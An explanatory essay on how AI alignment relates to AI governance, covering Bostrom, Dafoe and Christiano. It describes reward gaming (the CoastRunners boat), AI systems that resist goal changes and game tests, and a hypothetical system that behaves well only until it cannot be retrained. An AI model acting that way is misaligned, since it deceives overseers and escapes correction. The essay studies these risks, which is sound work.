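# AI Alignment as a Part of AI Governance

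## Background: alignment, governance and the people working on each in 2018

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals people intend. AI governance refers both to the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and to the study of them. Both fields grew out of the same worry, that machines far more capable than people could do irreversible harm, and in the late 2010s they shared funders, conferences and a fair number of authors. Between 2018 and 2020, several of those authors argued that making advanced AI go well is mainly a problem of governance. In their view, technical alignment is one part of that problem, along with deployment, misuse and the question of who benefits.

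### Why a capable system might pursue the wrong goal

In conventional software, a programmer writes out the steps the system follows, but in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the programmer instead writes a rule for scoring the system's behaviour. A training procedure then adjusts the system until it scores highly. The score, called the "reward", is only a proxy for what the programmer wants, and training pushes the system toward high-scoring behaviour even when the programmer wants something else.

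*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the aim closely enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

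The agent had not malfunctioned. DeepMind researchers (2020) later explained that the points for targets had changed which behaviour was optimal, so going in circles was the best policy under that reward. A better learner would presumably have found the lagoon sooner, so the people who worried about such cases did not expect greater capability to solve them. Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could instead imitate human players, receive occasional human feedback, or train on many similar games to learn the usual goal of a race. They added that this last method could also carry a wrong lesson into a new setting.

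A boat going in circles illustrates the gap between reward and purpose, but it harms nobody, and the argument that such a gap could lead to catastrophe needs further premises. In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda, the political scientist Allan Dafoe collected the main ones from earlier writers. A highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, the system will have reason to gain resources and power and to keep people from changing the goal, since each of these helps it succeed. Tests may fail to reveal the problem, because a clever enough system could model the test and behave well until it ends. In 2018 these premises were supported by argument, and the boat example is not evidence for them.

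In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014). Good thought people would not need to invent anything after that, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By the 2010s many AI researchers took this condition seriously. Dafoe cited a survey in which most researchers thought superhuman AI was very likely to be beneficial, but a majority also gave at least a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

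### Safety, accident and misuse

AI safety is the technical field that works on building AI systems that are safe and beneficial, and alignment is one part of it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a test suite from DeepMind, illustrates the range of problems in the field with a set of small simulated environments, each of which poses one safety problem. Some concern the agent's goal, such as whether it games its reward or behaves differently when no supervisor is present. Others concern its reliability, such as whether it copes with conditions that differ from those of its training. Each environment also has a second score, hidden from the agent, which the researchers used to measure whether it did what they had intended. In effect, they deliberately recreated the gap between reward and intention seen in the boat race so that they could measure it.

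Part of the dispute is how broadly to read the phrase "the goals that people mean it to pursue". On a narrow reading, called intent alignment, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. Broader readings require that it succeed, or that its actions be good for people other than the operator.

Researchers also sorted the dangers by their cause. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when the builders of a machine learning system specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make some other implementation error. They strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left it out of the paper as a different class of problem. Technical researchers had therefore separated their own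 work from policy two years before Dafoe published his agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) points out that the 2016 paper classified accidents by the step in the technical design process at which things went wrong. It applied three of the 2016 problems to real cases to find what such frameworks miss. Classifying accidents by design step leaves no obvious place for causes outside the design process, such as a launch date that left no time for testing.

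Misuse risk comes from people who use AI to do harm. Sending a delivery drone to bomb an address is misuse, whereas a drone falling on a crowd because its vision system misread a shadow is an accident. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the standard early treatment, had 26 authors. It surveyed security threats and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and mitigate them. A misused system may do exactly what its operator intends, so alignment in the narrow sense does not protect against misuse. Some governance researchers soon added a further category, structural risk, for harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations between actors, with no one person or system at fault.

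The boundaries between these fields have shifted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that lists alignment as one of four unsolved safety problems, alongside "systemic safety", the safety of the larger context in which people deploy a system. "Safety" in this sense includes some of what Dafoe had assigned to governance. This is one reason to ask how broadly someone defines each field when they claim that one contains another.

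### The question after *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave both fields much of their vocabulary. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the "control problem", how to keep a superintelligent machine under control, at the centre of the subject. Its later chapters cover strategy, including races between developers, the benefits of collaboration and the best order for technologies to arrive in. He separated the two sides most plainly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which named two paramount problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The "political problem" is how to ensure that the people and institutions empowered by such systems use them for the common good.

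The article then shows how the politics can decide whether anyone solves the control problem in time. Suppose that a control method depends on the details of the finished system, and that designing, installing and testing it takes six months after everything else works. A developer with a two-year lead can afford the six months. A developer whose rivals are weeks behind cannot, because to stop is to hand the lead to someone less careful. A larger field makes this worse. If each team had an independent one-in-ten chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one of two teams would do so is 19 percent, and with ten teams it is 65 percent. (The one-in-ten is only an illustration, and real rivals react to one another. Bostrom made the point without numbers.)

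Lost performance has the same effect as lost time. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead, or a coalition of developers, can accept the slowdown. Bostrom thought the sacrifice might be temporary, lasting until better control methods arrive or until the leader has used its advantage to get everyone to coordinate. The extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system later became known as the "alignment tax".

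Bostrom asked how open AI developers should be. To him, sharing safety techniques looked good on almost any view. He thought sharing code and scientific insights would probably make the race between developers tighter, but would also make it less likely that a small group ends up with all the benefits. Sharing them could therefore make the control problem worse while helping with the political one, which makes it hard to treat either problem as just a part of the other.

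*Don't worry about superintelligence*, a scholarly reply to the book, grants that the danger is not zero. But it argues that people may rationally act on the assumption that they will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. Part of this disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is. But anyone who relies on ordinary research to produce a solution also relies on developers having the time to find it and a reason to use it, and in the race Bostrom describes, they might have neither.

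In his January 2017 talk *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom listed three tasks on one slide: solve intelligence, solve scalable control, and solve the AI governance problem. Under "technical research agendas" he listed eleven lines of work, from interpretability to corrigibility (building systems that accept correction). The only text on the governance slide was its title and an ellipsis.

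### Who was working on what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on the mathematical theory of highly capable agents, including how to build one that would let people correct it. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, and DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, were both trying to build very capable AI, and each had a safety team. The two teams ran experiments on the learning systems of the day, and in 2017 they jointly published a method for training agents using human judgements of the agents' behaviour.

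The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, directed by Bostrom, did both technical and strategic work. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded some of this research, FHI's governance group evolved from a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center that dates from 2015. The group, led by Dafoe, took the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. Dafoe reported in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that it had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and had produced more than ten pieces of research that year.

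Governance was also the younger field. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), Dafoe recalled several people at a conference at Asilomar in California saying that AI strategy, as they then called the subject, was where AI safety had been two years earlier. He said that interest in safety had still been almost secret at that earlier point, and repeated a story about a doctoral student and a supervisor who ran into each other at a safety conference in Puerto Rico, neither having known that the other cared about the subject. Dafoe thought governance lagged because AI researchers had been the first to see the problem, while social scientists and policymakers were further from it.

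Alignment and governance work shared many staff and authors. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, for instance, co-wrote both the 2016 paper on accidents and the 2018 report on malicious use. Any dispute between "the alignment people" and "the governance people" in these years involved perhaps a few dozen researchers, many of whom commented on one another's drafts.

The argument for treating alignment as a part of governance runs through a handful of texts, most of them not journal articles:

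- May 2017: Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, an article in the journal *Global Policy*.
- February 2018: *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage and colleagues, a report from several institutions.
- August 2018: Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a research agenda that FHI published, with a first draft from July 2017.
- 2018: Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a book chapter that went through versions from 2016 and was due to appear in an Oxford University Press collection in 2020.
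- November 2018: *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, a blog post by Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI.
- February 2019: *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short commentary by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe for the website Lawfare.
- September 2020: *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, an essay by Dafoe on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and work.

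### Three claims about how the fields relate

People who say that alignment is "part of" governance may mean any of three things, and brakes are a convenient way to tell them apart. (Dafoe himself listed car brakes among the ordinary things whose safety takes a lot of engineering.)

One claim is that alignment is one part of the governance problem, as brake design is one part of road safety. If road safety means everything that keeps people from dying on the roads, it includes brakes, speed limits, driving tests and the layout of junctions.

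Partition is the claim that safety and governance are separate and together cover all the work. With cars, for example, engineers would handle the vehicle and the road authority would handle everything else. The claim can fail because some work belongs to both sides, such as a legal standard for stopping distances, which needs engineers as well as regulators. It can also fail because some matters may belong to neither, such as a driver following the car in front more closely because the brakes are so good.

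AI alignment cannot be both a part of governance and separate from it if "governance" keeps one meaning. A writer can claim both only by using the word in a broad sense for the whole problem and in a narrow sense for the part that is not engineering.

Dependence is the claim that success in one field requires success in the other, or at least becomes easier with it. A law on stopping distances can't work until somebody can build a good enough brake, and even then the brake won't save lives if manufacturers leave it out to cut costs. Bostrom's six months of control work are an example, because the engineers have that time only if there is some slack in the race. Dependence doesn't show that either field contains the other.

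The three claims also call for different evidence. Containment is largely a matter of how broadly one defines "governance", so no experiment will settle it. One can test partition by looking for work that fits both categories or neither. Dependence is a claim about how developers, governments and machines behave, so whether it holds can vary by technology and decade, and it can be stronger in one direction than the other.

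## What the 2018 governance agenda says about alignment

Dafoe's research agenda of August 2018 is the fullest statement of the governance view from these years. Different passages in it support containment, partition and dependence. Loose wording may explain some of the conflict, since Dafoe wrote the agenda to introduce researchers to the field's open questions and warned in the preface that it was neither parsimonious nor comprehensive. But he knew about alignment research, and the people he thanked for comments, conversations or related work include Amodei, Leike and Yudkowsky.

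### The definition, the three clusters and the four risks

Dafoe describes the governance problem as how to design global norms, policies and institutions to best secure the "beneficial development and use" of advanced AI. By "advanced" he means substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2018.

The definition's aim is very broad and requires avoiding misalignment, since a superhuman system with the wrong goals is not beneficial. The means are narrower, because a training method that gives a system the right goals is not a norm, a policy or an institution. Taken literally, the definition makes governance responsible for ensuring that somebody finds such a method and that developers use it, but not for inventing it. Dafoe gave the same definition almost word for word in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for the machine learning conference NIPS.

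To motivate the work, Dafoe imagines that in a year's time a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, the laboratory would probably have superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months, which might include cyber operations, persuasion, engineering or AI research. It doesn't know which abilities will arrive first, how to build the system safely, or how hard that will be. Dafoe writes that the governance problem is to prepare for this scenario and all the other high-stakes implications of advanced AI.

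He divides the research into three clusters and illustrates them with the building of a new city. The "technical landscape" covers what is possible and at what cost, much as a city planner would follow the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers what the actors want, how they might harm one another and how they could cooperate instead. "AI ideal governance" covers which laws, norms and infrastructure would make the best city if everyone could agree to build it. He called work on ideal governance the least developed of the three.

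The agenda also names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Robust totalitarianism: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to its leaders.
- Great-power war: AI could reward whoever strikes first, or shift power so quickly that a rival attacks while it still can. It could also speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage.
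- Misaligned superhuman AI: people could build systems whose values differ from humanity's, and so cause extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thought this risk was likely much greater if laboratories and countries are racing, since safety measures plausibly take time and resources.
- Value erosion: competitors may face a steep trade-off, again and again, between what they ultimately care about and what keeps them in the competition.

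Misalignment is therefore one of the four kinds of danger listed. The list gives no probabilities, and the count doesn't measure how large each danger is.

### Alignment inside governance, or beside it

The agenda's table of contents makes alignment look like one part of AI governance. AI safety is the third of nine numbered sections, in the technical landscape cluster. Alignment also appears in the other two clusters. Under politics, Dafoe worries that rivals in a race will sacrifice safety for an advantage. Under ideal governance, he wants institutions that can protect people from non-aligned AI.

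In the introduction, Dafoe instead treats AI governance and AI safety as separate fields, often paired, that both aim to help humanity develop beneficial AI. Safety deals with the technical questions of how to build it. Governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it, and tries to make sure that those people have the incentives, time, training and resources to do so for everyone's benefit.

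In footnote 56, attached to the heading of the AI safety section, Dafoe calls AI safety a distinct, specialised field and says that safety and governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories for the work needed to build beneficial AI". This divides the work between two separate fields, whereas the section itself seemed to place safety within governance. Dafoe adds that the agenda summarises only the aspects of safety especially relevant to governance.

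This last remark explains why the agenda includes the section. Most of the agenda's own questions about safety concern what people need to know for governance, much as a city planner might study the price of steel without learning to make it. One question is how much money and time a safe system will take, and at what stage of development (Dafoe's "safety production function"). Another is whether outsiders will be able to tell if a system is safe, as they would need to do to enforce an agreement. The section lists technical aims, such as systems that accept correction and systems whose workings people can inspect, but refers readers to the technical literature for the methods.

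The 2018 agenda fits the view that alignment and governance are separate fields, at least as a division of labour, better than the view that alignment is part of governance. It does support the weaker claim that the governance problem includes making sure that somebody solves alignment and that developers adopt the solution. That is still a large claim, and it gives people who work on governance a reason to care about the progress of technical research, but it doesn't make that research a branch of their field.

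The division between safety and governance is not clean either. The phrase "can be used" is permissive, and reads more like a convention for labels than a finding about the work. Some of the work in the agenda fits both labels. For example, Dafoe asks whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If they could, non-experts might find it easier to judge the objectives politically, and inspectors might check compliance with an agreement while learning fewer technical secrets. By the introduction's test, this question belongs to safety because it is about how to build AI, but the reason to ask it is to make a treaty possible. Measuring computing power and forecasting progress are also hard to classify, because they are technical work that he puts under governance. "Exhaustive" is easier to defend than "exclusive", because any work that falls outside safety can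 be counted as governance.

Some of the confusion arises because Dafoe used "governance" in yet another sense in his talks. *Governing the AI Revolution*, an abstract from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation for a talk he gave while at Yale, has the same first two clusters but calls the third "AI governance". In that sense, the word covers the options for governing AI globally once the technical and political facts are known. Alignment is not part of governance there, since it belongs to a different cluster. Quoting Dafoe on what governance includes can therefore mislead readers if it isn't clear which sense he was using.

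### Could good institutions be enough?

The agenda's most ambitious claim about the two fields is that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with the four risks. Dafoe treats these risks as negative externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, in this case across borders and generations. He says the right institutions could let people radically reduce the risks and plausibly eliminate them, and that otherwise perhaps nothing short of a "technical miracle" would be enough. He hedges each step and gives little argument beyond the point about externalities, so necessity and sufficiency need to be tested separately.

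The claim that good institutions would be sufficient is most plausible for totalitarianism, war and value erosion, because these are political failures that working institutions would prevent almost by definition. Misalignment could still occur if every laboratory were careful, every government cooperated and money were plentiful, but nobody knew how to give a superhuman system the right goals. Good institutions could fund research and give the researchers time, but time only helps if the research succeeds, and then the technique and the institutions would be sufficient together. One view that Dafoe lists is that building a safe superintelligence would be like building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having made a test launch, in which case the research could take a very long time.

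Until an alignment technique exists, institutions can suffice only by stopping anyone from building the dangerous kind of system, though they might permit weaker or narrower ones. The agenda allows for such a ban. Dafoe writes that safety from non-aligned AI may require centralised control over development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and a ready ability to shut them down.

The 2018 agenda sketches four kinds of international body, each stronger than the last. The weakest sets safety standards, which the agenda describes as almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. The second also checks compliance and authorises countries to impose sanctions, and the third can enforce the rules itself. The strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, like the Atomic Development Authority once proposed for nuclear materials. Even the standards body depends on technical research,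 because if nobody knows what a safe superhuman system looks like, the only standard it can honestly set is a ban on building one.

Prevention has two drawbacks by the agenda's own standards. A permanent ban would deal with the risk from misaligned systems, but it would not deliver the "beneficial development and use" that defines the governance problem. And a would-be tyrant would like to capture a body that can watch every AI project and shut it down, which brings back the danger of totalitarianism. Dafoe recognizes this danger. He asks how to build government that is robust against sliding into totalitarianism, and names security and autonomy as two principles in tension.

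It is also uncertain whether a ban would hold. Dafoe thought six conditions would favour international cooperation, and AI looked worse than other domains on four of them. Countries would struggle to agree on what compliance means and to verify it, and both the temptation to cheat and the risk from a partner who cheats would be high. He thought AI might do better if the parties came to see existential danger in an unrestricted race. He also counted on fairly cooperative relations between China and the West, a judgement he made in 2018.

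Dafoe was more pessimistic by May 2022, when he wrote his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Drawing on his work with Waqar Zaidi, he argues there that military AI will probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. General advances in AI are worth far more outside the military, and the know-how is spread more widely. Inspectors could also monitor nuclear fuel and centrifuges. For AI in cyber operations, the most tangible equivalent is computer hardware, which also has peaceful uses everywhere.

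None of this refutes the agenda's sentence, because its truth depends on what "right" means. If the right institutions are whichever ones would keep everybody safe, they suffice by definition. As a claim about institutions that people might actually build, the sentence is doubtful for misalignment and more plausible for the other three risks.

A second passage in the agenda is easily confused with the first because it has nearly the same form. In discussing races, Dafoe says that great caution by developers before they deploy advanced systems may come close to being both necessary and sufficient for safety and alignment. Here the condition is caution, and institutions matter because competition reduces it. But caution suffices in the same way as a ban, because a cautious developer who can't align a system leaves it switched off. Even this may fail if the developer relies on testing, since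 Dafoe also warns that a clever system could learn to game the tests. To be sufficient, caution would have to include holding back a system that has passed every test, even with rivals close behind.

### Could a good technique be enough?

Dafoe allows one exception to the necessity half of his claim, a "technical miracle." He doesn't describe it, but the rest of the agenda suggests what it would require. The technique would cost little, take no extra time at the end of development and leave performance intact, and even hurried and careless teams could apply it correctly. No developer would then have a reason to leave it out, and misalignment might go away even in a badly governed world.

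The other risks would remain. Alignment in the narrow sense doesn't protect people from an operator who is a dictator. Dafoe notes that military personnel have historically been a check on leaders, because a leader needs their consent to repress people, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check. Better alignment makes that problem worse, since a weapon that reliably obeys is a better substitute for an obedient officer. The necessity claim therefore looks fairly strong for the four risks taken together. The way around it would be to have an aligned superintelligence solve the political problems too, but somebody would still have to decide whose instructions it follows.

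Whether misalignment alone makes governance necessary depends on how much performance must be given up for safety. Dafoe is less sure of that necessity in the agenda's section on safety than in its introduction. He says that if the trade-off between safety and performance is modest, and small gains in performance don't matter much, the world will not need "radical institutional innovation". If the trade-off is steep, it may need extreme measures. He lists a range of views on how difficult safety is, including the view that we don't know.

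Some of the views in that range require neither a miracle nor new institutions. On one view, safety is expensive but companies will pay for it anyway, because they don't want their systems to fail any more than a builder wants a bridge to fall down. On another, companies will start paying after a few accidents have brought lawsuits, regulation and pressure from customers. As Dafoe points out, this assumes that accidents people can recover from will come before one they can't. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that courts and regulators are institutions too, so the right ones already exist. That reply saves the claim but makes it a much weaker reason to build new institutions.

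Dafoe's 2022 chapter offers a simple model of what might happen in a race without good institutions. In this "war of attrition", two rivals keep raising the stakes until one gives up, and neither recovers what it spent. A standard result is that each spends, on average, a third of what the prize is worth to an average player. In one textbook case, each rival values the prize at a random amount between 0 and 1, which averages one half. Their combined spending is, on average, equal to the lower of the two valuations, which averages one third. Each rival therefore spends an average of one sixth, which is a third of one half.

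In the chapter, the rivals are great powers that compete by accepting risk. Dafoe supposes that winning would be as much better than the present as a nuclear war would be worse. A leader who would give up a third of the prize's value to compete for it should then be willing to accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. That figure is an average, and a leader who valued the prize unusually highly would accept a higher risk.

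He considers it good news that rational actors in this model don't race all the way to the bottom, but he thought a real race could be much worse. Leaders may be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake, and the model assumes that each side can see how much risk the other is taking. If each side privately thinks its own systems are the safe ones, both will feel justified in taking more risk. The calculation is about nuclear war and uses illustrative inputs, so it doesn't estimate the risk of misalignment, but it does show why good intentions on each side might not be enough to prevent a dangerous race.

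Governance also depends on alignment. Dafoe's agenda lists arrangements that might depend on the nature of the safety problem, including protection for whistleblowers, a role for AI scientists in decisions, technical verification of systems and negotiations over a system's goals. Inspectors can't verify that a system is safe if an unsafe one would look identical from the outside, however strong the political will.

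Dafoe's 2020 essay offers a better formulation than "necessary and sufficient", which is that work on managing competition and work on AI safety are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They are substitutes in that progress on either can lower the burden on the other, and complements when, for example, better technical verification makes a global agreement easier. If they are substitutes over some range, neither is strictly necessary there, and the useful question is how much of one would make up for a shortage of the other. The answer would depend on how much developers must give up for safety and how hard they are racing, and Dafoe did not claim to know either.

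### "All the non-technical stuff"

Dafoe (2019) split the definition of governance in two in a set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. Descriptively, governance is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. An alignment technique is not a process for making decisions, so this version leaves even less room than the 2018 agenda did for counting alignment as a part of governance.

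Dafoe's 2018 agenda says that the field studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, "focusing on the political, economic, military, governance, and ethical dimensions". The 2020 essay repeats the part about navigating the transition but omits the list of dimensions. Its opening could therefore describe almost anything done about AI risk, although the next sentence narrows the subject to how people make decisions about AI and what would help them decide well.

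In comments on the essay, gathered in *All of Pongo's Comments + Replies*, a forum user called Pongo asked why it was helpful to put people who would steer a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in the same category as people who would write policy to protect equality as ordinary AI spreads through the economy. Pongo found this more confusing than thinking about the two groups separately. Markus Anderljung, whom Dafoe had thanked for input on the essay and who later became head of research at GovAI, replied that the field was young, that the two problems called for some of the same expertise, and that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing. Pongo doubted that the expertise overlapped, since studying nuclear weapons didn't seem to teach anyone much about inequality.

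Pongo quoted the essay's opening definition and said it seemed synonymous with the whole AI risk problem. Pongo guessed that governance might really mean "all the non-technical stuff that we need to sort out regarding AI risk". Anderljung called this a great first guess and basically his favourite definition, though he said negative definitions are not very satisfactory. He offered a more precise version with a descriptive part, about the context and institutions that shape what developers and users do, and a normative part, about how to navigate the transition. He admitted that this was not quite right either. Pongo found the negative definition useful but was still not convinced that any positive one would cover the same work.

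In a comment thread, a colleague of Dafoe's described governance as the non-technical part of the problem rather than the whole problem. The remark doesn't commit Dafoe to that definition, but it agrees with footnote 56. Taken literally, though, "non-technical" would exclude much of the agenda's technical cluster, including the work on measuring computing power and verifying what systems do.

### The political control problem

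In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe keeps the two-part definition but adds "safe" to the list of what makes a decision good. He also stresses that governance means much more than what governments do. He now says only that global institutions "ultimately may be required" to avoid the greatest dangers of great-power competition. This claim is much weaker than the one from 2018, which suggested that institutions would be enough.

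There are still four clusters of risk, but two have changed. The totalitarianism cluster now also covers inequality and social turbulence. The misalignment cluster is now titled "the problems of control, alignment, and political order" and includes an old question of political science, which is how a society can control powerful bodies such as corporations, armies and political parties. Every society has to do this, and Dafoe calls it the political "control problem". He says it remains unsolved because the existing solutions are patchwork and sometimes fail catastrophically, as in a military coup. He argues that the problem of controlling AI is analogous, and offers this reframing for people who find the idea of out-of-control AI implausible.

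In 2018, Dafoe had already compared alignment to the task of making the profit motive serve society, and gave Enron's accounting and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as examples of failure. The chapter adds a mechanism by describing alignment as a form of the principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) hands a task to someone else (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. Social scientists have long studied this problem, and their remedies include oversight, transparency, whistleblowers, representation and other kinds of institutional design. In 2022 almost everyone working on AI alignment was an AI researcher, and Dafoe thought the work would gain from experts in social science and governance.

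The similarity places alignment and governance in a larger class, the control of powerful agents, but doesn't make alignment a part of governance. It also weakens the 2018 agenda's division between technical and governance questions, because if political scientists can contribute to aligning a machine, then how to build AI is not a purely technical question.

How much they could contribute depends on how far the remedies apply to AI, and the analogy is weaker there because the remedies rely on facts about people. A general can lose his job or go to prison. A fraud usually needs several people, and one of them may talk. The overseers are about as clever as those they oversee. Dafoe concedes that an AI agent might be so much more intelligent than the principal that the principal would not know what questions to ask. On the other hand, developers can copy an AI system, run the copies through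 thousands of tests and retrain it when it does badly, none of which a president can do to a general. Each remedy would need its own argument. Separating powers might still work if different systems check one another, but only if they don't collude. A law protecting whistleblowers would protect the people in the laboratory but would not make the system itself report a fault.

The claim that the two control problems will "intertwine and compound" is the more worrying part of the comparison. Dafoe expects AI to strengthen some of the bodies that societies already struggle to control. If regulators have lost control of a corporation, regaining it is harder when the corporation's AI systems faithfully do what it wants. If the corporation loses control of those systems too, regulators have two things to control, and the people who would normally answer for the systems can't control them either.

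## Intent alignment and the cost of insisting on it

Dafoe's comparison between AI systems and corporations is about agents whose aims differ from those of the people they serve. Paul Christiano had already defined alignment by aims alone. In his 2018 post, he called an AI system aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is intent alignment, and Christiano defines the alignment problem as how to build powerful systems that have it.

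This narrow definition leaves a lot of work outside alignment, including much that Dafoe put under governance. It also makes it easier to ask what a developer would have to give up for alignment. A developer who insists on a system that is trying to help may have to spend more, wait longer or accept a weaker product. Whether it will do so depends partly on companies and governments.

### Trying, succeeding and being right

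Christiano separated alignment from competence by comparing an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or not know H well enough to realise that H would mind. None of these failures makes the assistant less aligned. An assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes and so be a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

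He also distinguishes intent alignment from having good values. An aligned system can make moral errors, as a person can, and correcting them is part of the alignment problem only when doing so helps the system try to do what H wants.

Suppose H prefers oranges, but the system believes H likes apples and buys apples. Christiano counts the system as aligned, because it is trying to get whatever H wants and is wrong about what that is. If it had known H prefers oranges and bought apples to earn a commission from the shop, it would be misaligned, although H would get the same apples. An aligned system would also try to reduce such mistakes. Before shopping, it would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying it would be to ask.

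Christiano earlier called the problem "AI control", following Bostrom, and changed the name to "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger of MIRI. The terms differ slightly. Control includes any way of coping with a machine whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as running it on a sealed-off computer, whereas alignment means preventing that difference.

Christiano admitted that his definition of intent alignment was extremely imprecise. It is not obvious what it means for a machine learning system to "try" to do something. Christiano thought it was a mistake to say that a system tries to maximise whatever score its developers trained it on. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people spend their lives trying to have as many as possible. He considered "what H wants" even harder to pin down, and treated clarifying it as part of the alignment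 problem. He expected a more precise concept to eventually replace his wording.

Three years later, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used essentially the same words. His stereotypical bad case was a system that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Because of this narrowness, Christiano's risk estimate covers only part of AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the interviewer remarks that his estimate of 10 percent is lower than many other people's. He replies that the figure covers only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI isn't trying to do it, and that it leaves out most of what people normally worry about.

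Other researchers wanted a wider definition, and some suspected that the narrow one would make the excluded problems look unimportant. Christiano had written that many of those problems seemed much less urgent to him. He withdrew the remark in the comments below the post, saying that it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities and that he mostly wanted to discuss the narrow problem separately.

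### Three assistants

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to cut its electricity bill. The system finds a freezer that nobody has opened for a month and switches it off, unaware that it contains vaccines. This system is aligned, but it did harm because it knew too little. The remedies are better information, more testing and a system that is readier to ask before it acts.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in reply to Christiano's post that this is the right place to draw the line. A system that is trying to do what people want can make mistakes, he wrote, but it seems much less likely to cause something like human extinction. This is convincing for the freezer, where the hospital can find the mistake, buy more vaccine and tell the system what it did wrong, but less so when the first mistake can't be undone. Christiano's own list of mistakes includes a serious one, that an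 aligned system might try to build another aligned system and fail.

Suppose the operator is a criminal who wants software that will lock the hospital's computers until the hospital pays a ransom. A system that does its best to write the software is aligned with its operator, and its reliability makes it more dangerous, as with an obedient autonomous weapon. The definition also doesn't settle who H is. If a company trains its model to turn down such requests, the model is aligned with the company when it refuses the criminal. If the company's managers want the ransom software, a refusal would have to come from something other than alignment with the company. For powerful systems, who H should be is a political question.

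A final hypothetical case is a system that handles the electricity bill perfectly and refuses to help the criminal. It behaves this way because it has worked out that its developers retrain systems that misbehave, and it intends to behave differently once they no longer can. The system has been misaligned all along, even though its conduct so far has been faultless.

This pretender would score higher on a test than the well-meaning system that switched off the freezer, so a developer who chose by score would pick the wrong one. Greater competence would help the well-meaning system, because it would learn about vaccines, but would make the pretender harder to catch. Defining alignment by motive therefore identifies the difference that matters most in the long run, but makes alignment hard to observe. A definition based on behaviour would be easier to check, but would count the pretender as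 aligned until its behaviour changed.

### "Make AI go well"

In April 2020, Shah's *A framework for thinking about how to make AI go well* summarised a talk in which Christiano placed alignment within the larger problem of making AI go well. Christiano drew this problem as a tree with three branches: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its impacts.

Competence is whether a system succeeds at what it is trying to do, so the vaccine freezer belongs in this category. Most AI research is already aimed at improving competence, and a more capable system can also do more damage, so people worried about catastrophe have usually looked for other problems to work on. Coping with impacts covers most of what people call AI policy or governance. The ransom software would belong on this branch, along with any other trouble AI causes while doing what its operators want.

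Christiano thus sees alignment as one part of a wider goal, as do people who claim that governance contains alignment. But he describes that goal in plain words rather than calling it governance, and he treats what is usually called governance as another part of it, alongside alignment. One can therefore agree with Dafoe about how much there is to do besides alignment and still deny that "governance" is a good name for all of it.

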